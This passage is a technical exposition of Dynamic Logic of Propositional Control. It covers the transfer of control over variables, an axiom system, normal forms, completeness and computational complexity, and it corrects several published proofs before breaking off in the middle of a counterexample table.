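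Now let φ be "agent 1 controls p". This is already true, so agents 1 and 2 can achieve it by doing nothing, and the second formula holds. The first formula fails because the transfer makes φ false, and agent 2 cannot make it true again by setting variables. Agent 2 would have to transfer p back.

(In the original counterexamples, φ is ⟨j ⇝_p i⟩⊤ and ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤. These amount to "j controls p" and "i controls p", because in DCL-PC an agent can give away exactly the variables it can set. A later section drops that assumption.)

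The goal "agent 1 controls p" also shows why the gain-and-loss result covers only objective goals. The coalition {1,2} contains both the giver and the receiver, yet it loses its contingent ability for this goal after the transfer. Agent 3, who has no part in the transfer, loses it too.

### What an agent can achieve by giving

Besides setting its variables (first-order control), an agent can give them away (second-order control). To describe what giving can achieve, van der Hoek and colleagues define a program for each agent i:

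give_i = the choice, over all variables p, of: controls(i, p)? ; (the choice, over all agents j, of: i ⇝_p j)

When agent i runs give_i, it gives one of the variables it controls to some agent, possibly itself. The starred program give_i∗ lets i distribute any number of its variables in any way. An agent with no variables cannot run give_i, but it can run give_i∗ by doing nothing.

There are now three ways to say that agent i can achieve φ on its own:

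- ◇_i φ: by setting its variables.
- ⟨give_i∗⟩ φ: by giving variables away.
- ⟨give_i∗⟩ ◇_i φ: by giving some away and then setting the ones it has left.

The first two each imply the third, but the third also covers goals that neither of them covers. In the small case, suppose agent 1 wants q to be true and agent 2 to control p. Agent 1 cannot transfer control of p just by setting variables, or make q true just by giving variables away. It can achieve both by giving p to agent 2 and then setting q to true.

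Van der Hoek and colleagues use the third formula to define a wider notion of control, which they write in capitals:

CONTROLS(i, φ) = ⟨give_i∗⟩ ◇_i φ ∧ ⟨give_i∗⟩ ◇_i ¬φ

If i controls φ in the original sense, it also CONTROLS φ, but the converse fails. The formula controls(i, controls(j, p)) is never true, because setting variables does not change who controls p. However, if i and j are different agents, CONTROLS(i, controls(j, p)) is true exactly when i controls p, since i can then either keep p or give it to j.

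Like the original notion, CONTROLS is based on contingent ability, so van der Hoek and colleagues overstate the second half of the definition when they say that the agent can "enforce" ¬φ.

Both notions also depend on the allocation. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that if a coalition leaves out an agent, there is no formula it controls in every model, because some allocation gives its members nothing. The coalition of all agents controls φ in every model exactly when, under each allocation, some valuations make φ true and others make it false. It therefore controls p in every model, but not p ∧ controls(1, p), which is false under every valuation if the allocation gives p to agent 2.

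### Which formulas an agent CONTROLS

The 2010 paper ends its study of control with a theorem that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for CONTROLS(i, φ) to be true. The theorem relies on a normal form, explained in the next section, that lists for each allocation the valuations that make a formula true.

Call each combination of an allocation and a valuation a point. Starting from the current point, agent i can reach another point if two conditions hold:

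- The new allocation differs from the current one only in that i has given away some of its variables, or none.
- The new valuation differs from the current one at most in variables that i *still* controls under the new allocation.

According to the theorem, CONTROLS(i, φ) is true exactly when i can reach both a point where φ is true and a point where φ is false.

In the paper's example, agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q and r, and agent 3 controls nothing. Currently p and r are true and q is false. The 27 allocations and 8 valuations combine to give 216 points, but agent 1 can reach only four of them.

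| What agent 1 does | Controller of p | p | ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r | controls(3, p) | both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | agent 1 | true | false | false | false |
| keeps p and sets it to false | agent 1 | false | true | false | false |
| gives p to agent 2 | agent 2 | true | false | false | false |
| gives p to agent 3 | agent 3 | true | false | true | false |

Agent 1 CONTROLS a formula if the formula's column contains both "true" and "false". It therefore CONTROLS ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r and controls(3, p), but not their conjunction. The original notion of control depends only on the first two rows, where agent 1 keeps p, so in that sense agent 1 controls ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r but not controls(3, p).

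For larger cases, one can count the reachable points directly. With n agents, agent i can keep a variable and give it either of two values, or pass it to one of the n − 1 other agents with its present value. Each variable therefore has n + 1 possibilities, so if i controls m variables, it can reach (n + 1)^m points. In the small case, with two variables and three agents, agent 1 can reach 16 points.

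The last column of the table is odd because agent 1 seems able to bring about that conjunction by setting p to false and then giving p to agent 3. Van der Hoek and colleagues say it cannot, because agent 1 can no longer make p false after giving p away. That is true, but it matters only because their definition requires all transfers to happen before any variable is set.

Swapping the operators removes the restriction, because in ◇_i ⟨give_i∗⟩ φ agent i can set its variables before giving them away. This order covers everything the original order covers, since whatever i sets after giving, it could have set before. It also covers goals such as the conjunction in the last column. In the characterisation, the second condition then allows changes to any variable that i controlled *at the start*, so there are 2n possibilities for each variable and agent 1 in the example can reach six points.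 This order is the better choice for working out what an agent can bring about single-handedly, unless the system being modelled requires agents to give before they set.

### Describing what an agent has lost

The classification in *Beyond Ability* has four named cases, which offer a short way to describe what the giver has lost after a transfer.

| Category | Can guarantee φ | Can guarantee ¬φ |
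|---|---|---|
| full control | yes | yes |
| positive determination | yes | no |
| adverse determination | no | yes |
| full inability | no | no |

On a board that requires unanimous consent, each member has adverse determination over a motion, because each can block it but cannot pass it alone. If any one of several monitors can trigger an emergency shutdown, each has positive determination over the shutdown, because each can guarantee that it happens but cannot prevent it alone.

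*Beyond Ability* shows how a coalition's category can change when new members join, given that the coalition can gain guarantees but never lose them. The gain-and-loss result shows that the same is true when an agent receives a variable, and that an agent that loses a variable can lose guarantees but never gain them. After such a loss, an agent with full control may end up in any category. An agent with positive or adverse determination either stays where it is or drops to full inability, and an agent with full inability stays there.

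In the small case, agent 1's category changes as follows when it gives p to agent 2 and keeps q.

| Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p | full control | full inability |
| p ∨ q | full control | positive determination |
| p ∧ q | full control | adverse determination |
| p ∨ r | positive determination | full inability |
| p ∧ r | adverse determination | full inability |
| p ↔ r | full inability | full inability |

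The classification is most helpful in the second and third rows because it distinguishes two cases in which agent 1 has lost full control. With p ∨ q, agent 1 can still bring the goal about, and with p ∧ q, it can still prevent it.

The classification does not capture the change in the last row. Before the transfer, agent 1 could match or avoid agent 2's value in reply. Afterwards it has no influence on the goal, but its category is the same. *Beyond Ability* warns that full inability does not make an agent irrelevant. Its example is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. Neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch alone, but together they can guarantee either.

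The paper also gives a test for this loss. An agent is a *dummy* for φ if adding it to a coalition never affects whether the coalition can guarantee φ. Before the transfer, agent 1 is not a dummy for p ↔ r, because agent 2 can guarantee p ↔ r only with agent 1's help. After the transfer, agent 1 is a dummy, because agent 2 can guarantee p ↔ r alone and no other coalition benefits from adding agent 1.

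A related measure counts how many agents it takes to decide an issue. A system is *k-robust* with respect to φ if no coalition of k or fewer agents can guarantee φ or guarantee ¬φ. The small case is 1-robust with respect to p ↔ r before the transfer but not afterwards, because agent 2 can then decide it alone. An organisation that forbids any one person from settling an issue can use this measure to check whether a proposed transfer would break that rule.

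The four categories don't help with forms of delegation that leave everyone's guarantees unchanged. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two AI-driven robots, a and b, that send commands to a warehouse gate at the same time. Robot a can command "open", "close" or "delegate", and robot b can command "open" or "close". The gate obeys a unless a delegates, in which case it is supposed to obey b. In a second version, the delegation is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates, whatever b commands.

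In both versions, a can guarantee that the gate is open and can guarantee that it is closed, while b can guarantee neither. Robot a therefore has full control and b has full inability, whether or not the delegation works. Every other coalition also has the same α-abilities in both versions, so no classification based on α-ability alone can reveal the fault.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the two versions by recording a coalition's *actual powers*, meaning exactly which outcomes remain possible under each action it can take. In the working version, agent a has one action that leaves only "open", one that leaves only "closed" and one that leaves both. In the broken version, agent a has no action that leaves both. The 2018 system Socially Friendly Coalition Logic has an operator that can express this difference. A formula using it is true when a coalition has an action that guarantees one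 thing while leaving the other agents able to bring about each of several alternatives.

With three or more agents, we cannot list each coalition's actual powers independently, because the lists for overlapping coalitions must be compatible. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) explain this requirement and give conditions for compatibility in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*.

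A failed transfer of the gate from a to b would be easier to detect in DCL-PC, because a successful one would take a from full control to full inability and b from full inability to full control. In the robot example, a keeps its authority, and delegating is only one of its options. The simplest check there is contingent ability, meaning whether b can open the gate when a's command is fixed at "delegate". It can in the working version but not in the broken one.

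## Proving laws that hold for every distribution of control

The rule about who gains and who loses from a transfer holds for every allocation and every valuation. Its proof was an argument about models, but one can also prove general laws inside the logic by deriving them from a few basic ones.

An *axiom system* consists of *axioms*, which are formulas accepted without proof, and rules for inferring further formulas. A *theorem* is any formula derivable from the axioms by these rules. The system is *sound* if every theorem is valid and *complete* if every valid formula is a theorem.

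Testing a law in the small case can require checking all 1,296 points, one for each combination of an allocation and a valuation. A proof avoids this work and shows which assumptions the law depends on. If the proof never uses exclusive control, the law also holds in systems where agents share variables, as long as the axioms the proof does use remain true there.

### The axioms of DCL-PC

Van der Hoek and colleagues take all objective tautologies, such as p ∨ ¬p, as axioms. Their proofs also use tautologies in which modal formulas replace the variables, such as ◇_1 p ∨ ¬◇_1 p, so the axiom is best read as including these.

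The system has two rules. *Modus ponens* gives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. *Necessitation* gives □_i φ and [τ]φ from a theorem φ, since a law that holds everywhere still holds after any reset or transfer. Necessitation does not apply to assumptions. For example, □_1 p does not follow from the assumption p, because agent 1 may be able to make p false.

The axioms for programs come from PDL.

| Name | Axiom | Meaning |
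|---|---|---|
| distribution | [τ](φ → ψ) → ([τ]φ → [τ]ψ) | one can apply modus ponens to what holds after τ |
| sequence | [τ₁ ; τ₂]φ ↔ [τ₁][τ₂]φ | running a sequence means running one part and then the other |
| choice | [τ₁ ∪ τ₂]φ ↔ [τ₁]φ ∧ [τ₂]φ | φ holds after every run of a choice if it does so for both options |
| test | [ψ?]φ ↔ (ψ → φ) | a test matters only if it succeeds |
| unfolding | [τ∗]φ ↔ φ ∧ [τ][τ∗]φ | repeating τ means stopping now or doing one round and repeating |
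| induction | φ ∧ [τ∗](φ → [τ]φ) → [τ∗]φ | what holds now and survives every round holds after any number of rounds |

One proves by induction that a protocol preserves an invariant. For the server and its two clients, one first proves Inv → [round] Inv for a single round. Necessitation gives [round∗](Inv → [round] Inv), and induction then gives Inv → [round∗] Inv.

The next group describes what agents can do by setting variables. A distribution axiom like the one for programs also holds for □_i.

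| Name | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| allocation | for each p, exactly one of controls(1, p), …, controls(n, p) is true | every variable has one controller |
| effect | ψ ∧ p ∧ controls(i, p) → ◇_i (ψ ∧ ¬p) | an agent can flip its own variable and leave the rest alone |
| T | □_i φ → φ | an agent may do nothing |
| B | φ → □_i ◇_i φ | an agent can undo any reset of its own variables |
| empty | □_∅ φ ↔ φ | the empty coalition can change nothing |
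| union | □_C □_D φ ↔ □_C∪D φ | two coalitions acting in turn can reach what they can reach together |

The effect axiom also holds with p and ¬p exchanged. In the small case, with ψ = ¬r, it yields ◇_1 (¬r ∧ q). The formula ψ must be objective and must not contain p. If ψ could contain p, setting ψ = p would yield ◇_i (p ∧ ¬p), which is never true.

Theorems of DCL-PC hold for every distribution of control because its allocation axiom requires only that each variable have exactly one controller. In CL-PC, the allocation never changes, so the axioms can list who controls what. In 2005, van der Hoek and Wooldridge wrote the DCL-PC axiom as a chain of two-place "exclusive or" symbols, which is also true when three agents control the same variable. The 2010 paper redefines the symbol to mean that exactly one formula in the list is true.

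The remaining axioms describe transfers.

| Name | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| atomic permanence | ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤ → ([i ⇝_p j] q ↔ q) | a transfer changes no truth value |
| persistence 1 | controls(i, p) → □_j controls(i, p) | setting variables changes nobody's control |
| persistence 2 | controls(i, p) → [j ⇝_q h] controls(i, p), if i ≠ j or p ≠ q | i keeps p unless i itself gives p away |
| precondition | ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤ → controls(i, p) | an agent can give away only what it controls |
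| transfer | controls(i, p) → ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩ controls(j, p) | an agent can give away whatever it controls, and the receiver then controls it |
| functionality | controls(i, p) → (⟨i ⇝_p j⟩φ ↔ [i ⇝_p j]φ) | a transfer that can run has one outcome |

Atomic permanence needs the condition ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩⊤ because, when the transfer cannot run, [i ⇝_p j] q is true whatever the value of q. Persistence 2 covers the case where another agent j tries to give away i's variable p. That transfer cannot run either, so the box formula is again true. The 2005 version assumed permanence for all programs, whereas the 2010 version assumes it only for single transfers and derives the general law that no program changes the truth of an objective formula.

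### Two proofs

The control axioms imply that if one agent can change the value of p, no other agent can. Suppose that p is true and agent i can make it false. By T, i can also leave p true, so i controls p. By allocation, a different agent j does not control p, so j cannot both make p true and make it false. Since j can leave p true, it cannot make p false, and so □_j p holds. The proof uses the allocation axiom, and the law fails when agents share control.

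The second law concerns an agent i that gives p to a different agent j, who immediately gives it back. The following derivation shows that i then controls p again.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | controls(i, p) | assumption |
| 2 | ⟨i ⇝_p j⟩ controls(j, p) | line 1, transfer |
| 3 | [i ⇝_p j] controls(j, p) | lines 1 and 2, functionality |
| 4 | controls(j, p) → ⟨j ⇝_p i⟩ controls(i, p) | transfer |
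| 5 | controls(j, p) → [j ⇝_p i] controls(i, p) | line 4, functionality |
| 6 | [i ⇝_p j](controls(j, p) → [j ⇝_p i] controls(i, p)) | line 5, necessitation |
| 7 | [i ⇝_p j][j ⇝_p i] controls(i, p) | lines 3 and 6, distribution |
| 8 | [i ⇝_p j ; j ⇝_p i] controls(i, p) | line 7, sequence |

Necessitation can be used in line 6 because line 5 is a theorem and does not depend on the assumption in line 1. Lines 2 and 4 show that both transfers can run, so line 8 is not vacuously true.

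The atomic permanence axiom ensures that every variable keeps its value through both transfers. Persistence 2 ensures that every variable other than p keeps its controller, and allocation ensures that nobody but i controls p at the end. The round trip therefore restores every value and every fact about control.

Van der Hoek and colleagues state the law for every formula φ:

controls(i, p) → (φ ↔ [i ⇝_p j ; j ⇝_p i]φ)

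The printed proof has to infer a possible transfer from control, so it needs the transfer axiom. It instead cites the precondition axiom, which supports the reverse inference. The law does not cover what happens between the transfers. In the loan described earlier, agent 2 set p to false before returning it, so agent 1 recovered control of p but not its old value.

The proof extends from facts about values and control to every φ only if such facts determine the truth of all formulas and the axioms can prove that they do.

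### A normal form for every formula

According to the normal form theorem, every DCL-PC formula is provably equivalent to a list of permitted valuations for each allocation. The formula is true when the current valuation is on the list for the current allocation. In symbols, the normal form of φ is

⋁_υ (υ ∧ ⋁ Π_υ)

where ⋁ joins formulas with "or". Each υ describes an allocation in full, for example controls(1, p) ∧ controls(2, q), and Π_υ is the set of valuations permitted under it, each also described in full, for example p ∧ ¬q.

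Take two distinct agents i and j, three variables p, q and r, and the formula

⟨i ⇝_p j⟩ (q ∧ ◇_j (p ∧ r))

It is true when i can give p to j, with the result that q is true and j can make p ∧ r true. One can work out what this requires before the transfer:

1. The transfer can run only if i controls p.
2. The transfer does not change q, so q must be true already.
3. After the transfer j controls p, so j can make p ∧ r true if r is true or j controls r.
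4. Giving away p changes neither the value of r nor its controller, so one can check both beforehand.

The formula is therefore equivalent to

controls(i, p) ∧ q ∧ (r ∨ controls(j, r))

which contains no operator for a transfer and no ability beyond who controls which variable. Its normal form covers the eight allocations as follows.

| Allocation | Number of allocations | Permitted valuations |
|---|---|---|
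| j controls p | 4 | none |
| i controls p, j controls r | 2 | the four in which q is true |
| i controls p and r | 2 | the two in which q and r are true |

The formula is true at 12 of the 64 points. The reduced version also helps diagnose why a plan fails. In the small case, with agent 1 as i and agent 2 as j, agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls r, so the plan fails only because q is false. Agent 1 can fix this by setting q to true before it gives away p.

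To prove the theorem, van der Hoek and colleagues show how to build the lists for a formula from the lists for its parts:

- For a variable p, permit the valuations in which p is true, under every allocation.
- For ¬ψ, permit the valuations that ψ's lists leave out.
- For ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, merge the two lists for each allocation.
- For ◇_C ψ, permit every valuation that C can turn into one on ψ's list by resetting the variables it controls under that allocation.
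- For [i ⇝_p j]ψ, consider each allocation separately. If i controls p, copy ψ's list from the allocation that the transfer produces. If i does not control p, permit every valuation, because the transfer cannot run.

The axioms justify every step. For example, Persistence 1 lets one handle ◇_C separately under each allocation, because resetting variables never changes the allocation. The axioms for sequences, choices and tests reduce larger programs to single transfers.

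The printed proof contains a slip that would affect any implementation. For choices, it replaces [τ₁ ∪ τ₂]ψ with [τ₁]ψ ∨ [τ₂]ψ, although the choice axiom requires ∧. In the small case, this clause would make [1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2] ◇_2 q true, although agent 1 may give away p instead of q.

The 2005 paper used a narrower normal form, σ ∧ ω, in which σ is an objective formula and ω lists the permitted allocations. Because all permitted allocations share the same valuations in this form, it cannot express p ∨ controls(1, q), which permits every valuation when agent 1 controls q but only those with p true otherwise. With two agents and two variables, the narrower form can express only 226 of the 65,536 inequivalent formulas.

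### Counting formulas and removing iteration

With n agents and k variables there are n^k allocations and 2^k valuations, which makes (2n)^k points. Normal forms correspond one-to-one with sets of points, so there are 2^((2n)^k) inequivalent formulas. Two agents and two variables give 16 points and 2^16 = 65,536 inequivalent formulas. The small case has 1,296 points, and its number of inequivalent formulas has 391 digits. Because the number is always finite, anyone who kept writing new formulas forever would reach a point after which each one is equivalent to an earlier one.

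This makes the star operator redundant. Repeated unfolding turns [τ∗]ψ into an endless conjunction:

ψ ∧ [τ]ψ ∧ [τ][τ]ψ ∧ [τ][τ][τ]ψ ∧ …

There are only finitely many inequivalent formulas, so some member of this sequence must be equivalent to an earlier one. Each member is the previous one with [τ] added in front, so the sequence repeats from that point, up to equivalence, and a finite conjunction λ is enough. To prove this from the axioms, one shows that λ → [τ]λ is a theorem and then derives λ → [τ∗]λ by necessitation and induction.

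With two agents and two variables, the number of formulas limits λ only to tens of thousands of members. A limit based on allocations is much lower. Transfers change only the allocation, so if a run returns to an earlier allocation, removing the rounds in between does not affect the result. No outcome therefore needs more than n^k − 1 rounds, which is three for two agents and two variables, and 80 in the small case. The server protocol needs even fewer. Under Inv, the second round reverses the first, so [round∗]φ is equivalent to φ ∧ [round]φ.

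### Completeness and compactness

Completeness now follows quickly. Suppose that a formula φ has no proof. The normal form of ¬φ must then permit at least one valuation under at least one allocation, because if all its lists were empty, one could prove that ¬φ is contradictory and so prove φ. That valuation and allocation together form a model in which ¬φ is true, so φ is not valid. Every valid formula therefore has a proof. Van der Hoek and colleagues present the argument using maximal consistent sets, a standard device in modal logic, but the normal form supplies the model. The result covers both of their semantics, given the correction to the Kripke clause described earlier. (With the clause as printed, the empty axiom would not even be sound.)

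The logic is also *compact*, meaning that whatever follows from an infinite set of assumptions already follows from finitely many of them. PDL is not compact, because one can assume that p is false after some number of runs of a program a, and also that p is true now, after one run, after two runs and so on. Any finite set of these assumptions is consistent, but together they contradict each other. In DCL-PC, finitely many of them are already contradictory, because repeating a transfer program beyond a fixed number of rounds reaches no new distribution of control.

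The proof of compactness keeps one assumption from each group of equivalent ones, which leaves a finite set. The published argument gives the number of inequivalent formulas as 2^(nk), but the correct bound, from the same paper, is 2^(2^(nk)). With two agents and two variables, there are 16 points and 65,536 inequivalent formulas. Sixteen assumptions are still always enough in this case, because one can keep a single assumption for each point that the assumptions rule out. If each kept assumption rules out its point, the kept assumptions are true at exactly the same points as the whole set.

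### Pushing updates inward

Herzig and Troquard prove completeness without listing points. Their logic, DLPC, has four kinds of basic step: setting a variable to true, setting it to false, taking control of it away from an agent, and giving an agent control of it. Several agents, or none, can control a variable. A later section describes the logic's models. Here c(i, p) means "agent i controls p".

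Each basic step can always run and has exactly one outcome. For this reason, one can move its operator past "not" and "or" until it stands directly in front of a variable or a statement c(i, p), and then remove it. The laws that permit these moves are called *reduction axioms*:

- ⟨step⟩¬φ ↔ ¬⟨step⟩φ
- ⟨step⟩(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ ⟨step⟩φ ∨ ⟨step⟩ψ
- ⟨set p to true⟩ p ↔ ⊤, and ⟨set p to false⟩ p ↔ ⊥
- ⟨i gains p⟩ c(i, p) ↔ ⊤, and ⟨i loses p⟩ c(i, p) ↔ ⊥
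- In front of any other variable or control statement, a step has no effect, and one can delete it.

A transfer from i to j requires that i control p, after which i loses p and j gains it:

⟨i ⇝_p j⟩φ = c(i, p) ∧ ⟨i loses p⟩⟨j gains p⟩φ

Similarly, for agent i to set p, it must control p. Suppose that agent 1 sets p to false and then gives it to agent 3, with the goal ¬p ∧ c(3, p) ∧ ¬c(1, p). Written out in full, the claim that this plan succeeds is

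c(1, p) ∧ ⟨set p to false⟩ (c(1, p) ∧ ⟨1 loses p⟩⟨3 gains p⟩ (¬p ∧ c(3, p) ∧ ¬c(1, p)))

One starts with the innermost step and works outwards.

| Operator removed | Formula it applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gains p | ¬p ∧ c(3, p) ∧ ¬c(1, p) | ¬p ∧ ¬c(1, p) |
| 1 loses p | ¬p ∧ ¬c(1, p) | ¬p |
| set p to false | c(1, p) ∧ ¬p | c(1, p) |

Only c(1, p) ∧ c(1, p) remains, so the plan succeeds exactly when agent 1 controls p at the start. The calculation does not involve the other variables or agents, whereas a full normal form would contain a list for every allocation of the whole system.

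The completeness proof starts from a valid DLPC formula, whose reduced form is a tautology of ordinary propositional logic when the control statements are treated as extra variables. The reduced form therefore has a propositional proof, and the reduction axioms let us derive the original formula from it. This derivation replaces formulas inside larger ones, so the system also needs a rule that if φ and φ′ are equivalent, so are ⟨step⟩φ and ⟨step⟩φ′.

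Herzig and Troquard show that a reduced formula is at most three times as long as the original. This bound no longer holds when they add ability to the logic. Their axiom stating that coalition C may reset p contains three copies of φ: one for leaving p alone, one for setting it to true, and one for setting it to false. The last two also require that a member of C control p. Resetting four variables one after another can therefore produce 81 copies.

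### Fixed agents and variables

The proof for DCL-PC assumes fixed, finite sets of agents and variables. Which laws hold depends on the set of agents. For example, ¬controls(1, p) → controls(2, p) is a theorem if agents 1 and 2 are the only ones, but is not valid if there is a third. Open systems were part of the motivation for DCL-PC, yet none of its programs can add an agent, so a modeller has to include every possible future agent from the start and let it control nothing until it arrives.

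However, there is a way to obtain laws that do not depend on the number of agents. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge observe that any satisfiable formula can be satisfied with only the agents it names and one more. Unnamed agents matter only because they may control variables that the named agents do not, and a single additional agent can control all of those. So if a law that names two agents is proved for three agents, it holds however many others are present.

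An infinite supply of variables causes less trouble, because each formula mentions only finitely many. Herzig and Troquard allow infinitely many, as do Balbiani and colleagues in their version of DCL-PC. The star is redundant even with infinitely many variables. In *Dynamic logic of propositional assignments*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard report that DL-PA, whose basic programs set variables to true or false, is compact and that its star can be eliminated.

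With infinitely many agents, the allocation axiom would become an infinitely long formula, and compactness would fail. The assumptions "agent 1 does not control p", "agent 2 does not control p" and so on for every agent are inconsistent together, because they leave p without a controller. Yet any finite number of them are consistent, because some other agent may control p.

### Does the language add anything?

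If every DCL-PC formula reduces to variables and control statements joined by "not", "and" and "or", one can object that the operators for ability and transfer are unnecessary. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a closely related objection about *quantified Boolean formulas*, which extend propositional logic with ∃p, "for some value of p", and ∀p, "for every value of p".

In the small case, the claim that agent 1 can guarantee p ∨ r becomes

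∃p ∃q ∀r ∀s (p ∨ r)

which is true. After agent 1 gives p to agent 2, the same claim becomes

∃q ∀p ∀r ∀s (p ∨ r)

which is false. The quantifiers give the right answers, but they mention no agents, and the only trace of the transfer is that p has moved from one group of quantifiers to another. If the allocation is unknown, one also needs extra variables for who controls what. With p as the only variable, and c true when agent 1 controls it, ◇_1 φ becomes φ ∨ (c ∧ ∃p φ). With more variables, one has to repeat this construction for each of them.

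Van der Hoek and colleagues concede that DCL-PC may have no more expressive power than quantified Boolean formulas, but argue that it is more natural to use. Quantified Boolean formulas have no explicit notion of agency or of changes in control, and encoding these produces formulas that are "unintuitive and hard to understand". They do not test this claim with users, but the ring protocol supports it. The DCL-PC program specifies who passes the resource to whom and under what condition, and a reader can compare it line by line with the system. A translation into quantifiers would be harder to check for mistakes.

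DCL-PC can also express laws more briefly than plain propositional logic. The reductions above can make a formula far longer, and the complexity results in the next section imply that no efficient procedure can always remove the ability operators, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. Quantified Boolean formulas have quantifiers as compact as ◇_C, so the case for using DCL-PC instead of them rests on readability.

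## Checking a system by machine and what it costs

Quantified Boolean formulas are harder to read than DCL-PC, but they are a good guide to how much computation it takes to check a DCL-PC formula. There are two kinds of check. *Model checking* means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model, for example whether agent 3 can make r true after a particular handover. *Satisfiability* checking means deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model. It also settles validity, because φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable.

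Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input:

- *NP*: every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- *PSPACE*: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory.
- *EXPTIME*: a computer can solve the problem in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe all three differ, though nobody has proved it. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

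The measured complexity of model checking depends on what counts as the input. A DCL-PC model is very short because it lists only a truth value and a controller for each variable. A model checker for PDL receives every state and transition of the system, and runs in time polynomial in the size of that input. But the number of states can be exponential in the number of variables, so writing out the input can itself take exponential time.

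### Ability operators as quantifiers

The operator ◇_C amounts to "for some values of C's variables", and □_C to "for all values of C's variables". Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, and one can rewrite any such formula as a question about ability. Take

∃p ∀q ∃r φ

where φ is objective and contains no other variables. Give p to agent 1, q to agent 2 and r to agent 3, with any starting values. The formula is true exactly when ◇_1 □_2 ◇_3 φ is true in this model.

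Each variable needs its own agent. If agent 1 controlled both p and r, the last operator would be ◇_1 again, and agent 1 could change p after seeing agent 2's choice of q. For satisfiability, one adds controls(1, p) ∧ controls(2, q) ∧ controls(3, r) to rule out every other allocation.

So both problems are PSPACE-hard for CL-PC, in which control never passes from one agent to another. They are also in PSPACE, because a computer can check the possible combinations of values one at a time, reusing the same memory. The open question was whether transfer programs, and the star in particular, make the problems harder.

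### Turning control into ordinary variables

The answer came from translating DCL-PC into DL-PA, a simpler logic. A DL-PA model is just a valuation, and the basic programs are +p, which sets p to true, and −p, which sets it to false. Balbiani and colleagues made the translation in 2013 by treating "i controls p" as one more variable, c(i, p).

| DCL-PC | DL-PA |
|---|---|
| i ⇝_p j | c(i, p)? ; −c(i, p) ; +c(j, p) |
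| ◇_i φ | ⟨reset_i⟩ φ, where reset_i runs the next program once for each variable p in φ |
| agent i may reset p | skip ∪ (c(i, p)? ; +p) ∪ (c(i, p)? ; −p) |

A transfer becomes a test followed by two assignments. The order of the assignments matters when an agent gives a variable to itself. Removing the agent's control and then restoring it changes nothing, but the reverse order would leave the variable without a controller.

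The formula ⟨2 ⇝_r 3⟩ ◇_3 r, which states that agent 3 can make r true once agent 2 has handed it over, becomes

⟨c(2, r)? ; −c(2, r) ; +c(3, r)⟩ ⟨skip ∪ (c(3, r)? ; +r) ∪ (c(3, r)? ; −r)⟩ r

The small case now has 16 variables, four for facts and twelve for control. Six are true at the start: p, s, c(1, p), c(1, q), c(2, r) and c(3, s). The first test succeeds because c(2, r) is true. The two assignments then make c(2, r) false and c(3, r) true. In the second program, the middle option can now run and sets r to true, so the formula holds.

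Checking satisfiability requires an additional formula stating that each variable has exactly one controller, because DL-PA allows valuations in which c(2, r) and c(3, r) are both true, or in which nobody controls r. Model checking does not need this formula, since the given allocation already meets the requirement and every translated transfer preserves it.

A translation in the other direction uses two agents, t and f. The variable p counts as true when t controls it and as false when f does, so +p becomes t ⇝_p t ∪ f ⇝_p t. The formula ⟨t ⇝_p t⟩⊤ expresses "t controls p" without an ability operator. Transfers alone therefore make DCL-PC as hard as DL-PA.

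### Two faulty proofs

In 2010 van der Hoek and colleagues correctly stated that model checking and satisfiability are PSPACE-complete for DCL-PC, but their proof was incorrect.

The algorithm is *nondeterministic*, which means that it may guess and accepts an input if at least one series of guesses leads to "yes". It guesses which option of τ₁ ∪ τ₂ to run and when to stop repeating a starred program. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that any such algorithm with polynomial memory can be converted into one that never guesses and still uses polynomial memory.

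The trouble is that the algorithm handles ¬ψ by evaluating ψ and reversing the answer. Take

¬⟨1 ⇝_p 2 ∪ 1 ⇝_q 2⟩ ◇_2 q

This is false in the small case, because agent 1 may give q to agent 2. But if the algorithm guesses the first option, it finds that agent 2 cannot make q true, reverses "no" to "yes" and accepts. To get the right answer, it would have to check every guess beneath a negation, which would make it an *alternating* algorithm. Alternating algorithms with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, so the argument showed only that model checking is in EXPTIME.

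(An implementer should also know that the printed pseudocode for ⟨τ⟩ψ evaluates the whole formula again after running τ, where it should evaluate ψ. With τ = skip, it never stops.)

In 2011, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues used the same strategy in *A dynamic logic of normative systems* to claim a PSPACE result for DL-PA with the star. The strategy failed again, and an erratum restricts the result to the language without the star.

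Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard noticed the gap in the 2010 proof, but in 2013 they overstated the complexity, claiming that both problems are EXPTIME-hard. Their argument used Peek, a game in which players E and A take turns, each changing at most one of their own variables. E wins as soon as a target formula becomes true. Deciding whether E has a winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete, so a short translation of Peek into DL-PA would have proved the claim.

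The translation adds a variable called nowin, meaning "E has no winning strategy". It starts out true and becomes false when the target is reached. The DL-PA formula states that the following holds after any series of moves, provided nowin is still true:

- The target is false.
- If it is E's turn, nowin stays true after every move she can make.
- If it is A's turn, nowin stays true after at least one move he can make.

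This formula was supposed to be true exactly when E has no winning strategy. In 2014 Balbiani and colleagues, now including François Schwarzentruber, published a small counterexample. E controls p, A controls q and r, all three are false, A moves first, and the target is p ∧ q. A can simply keep q false forever, so E has no winning strategy and the formula ought to be true. But consider this series of moves:

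| Moment | p | q | Next to move | nowin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | false | false | A | true |
| A sets q to true | false | true | E | true |
| E sets p to true | true | true | A | false |

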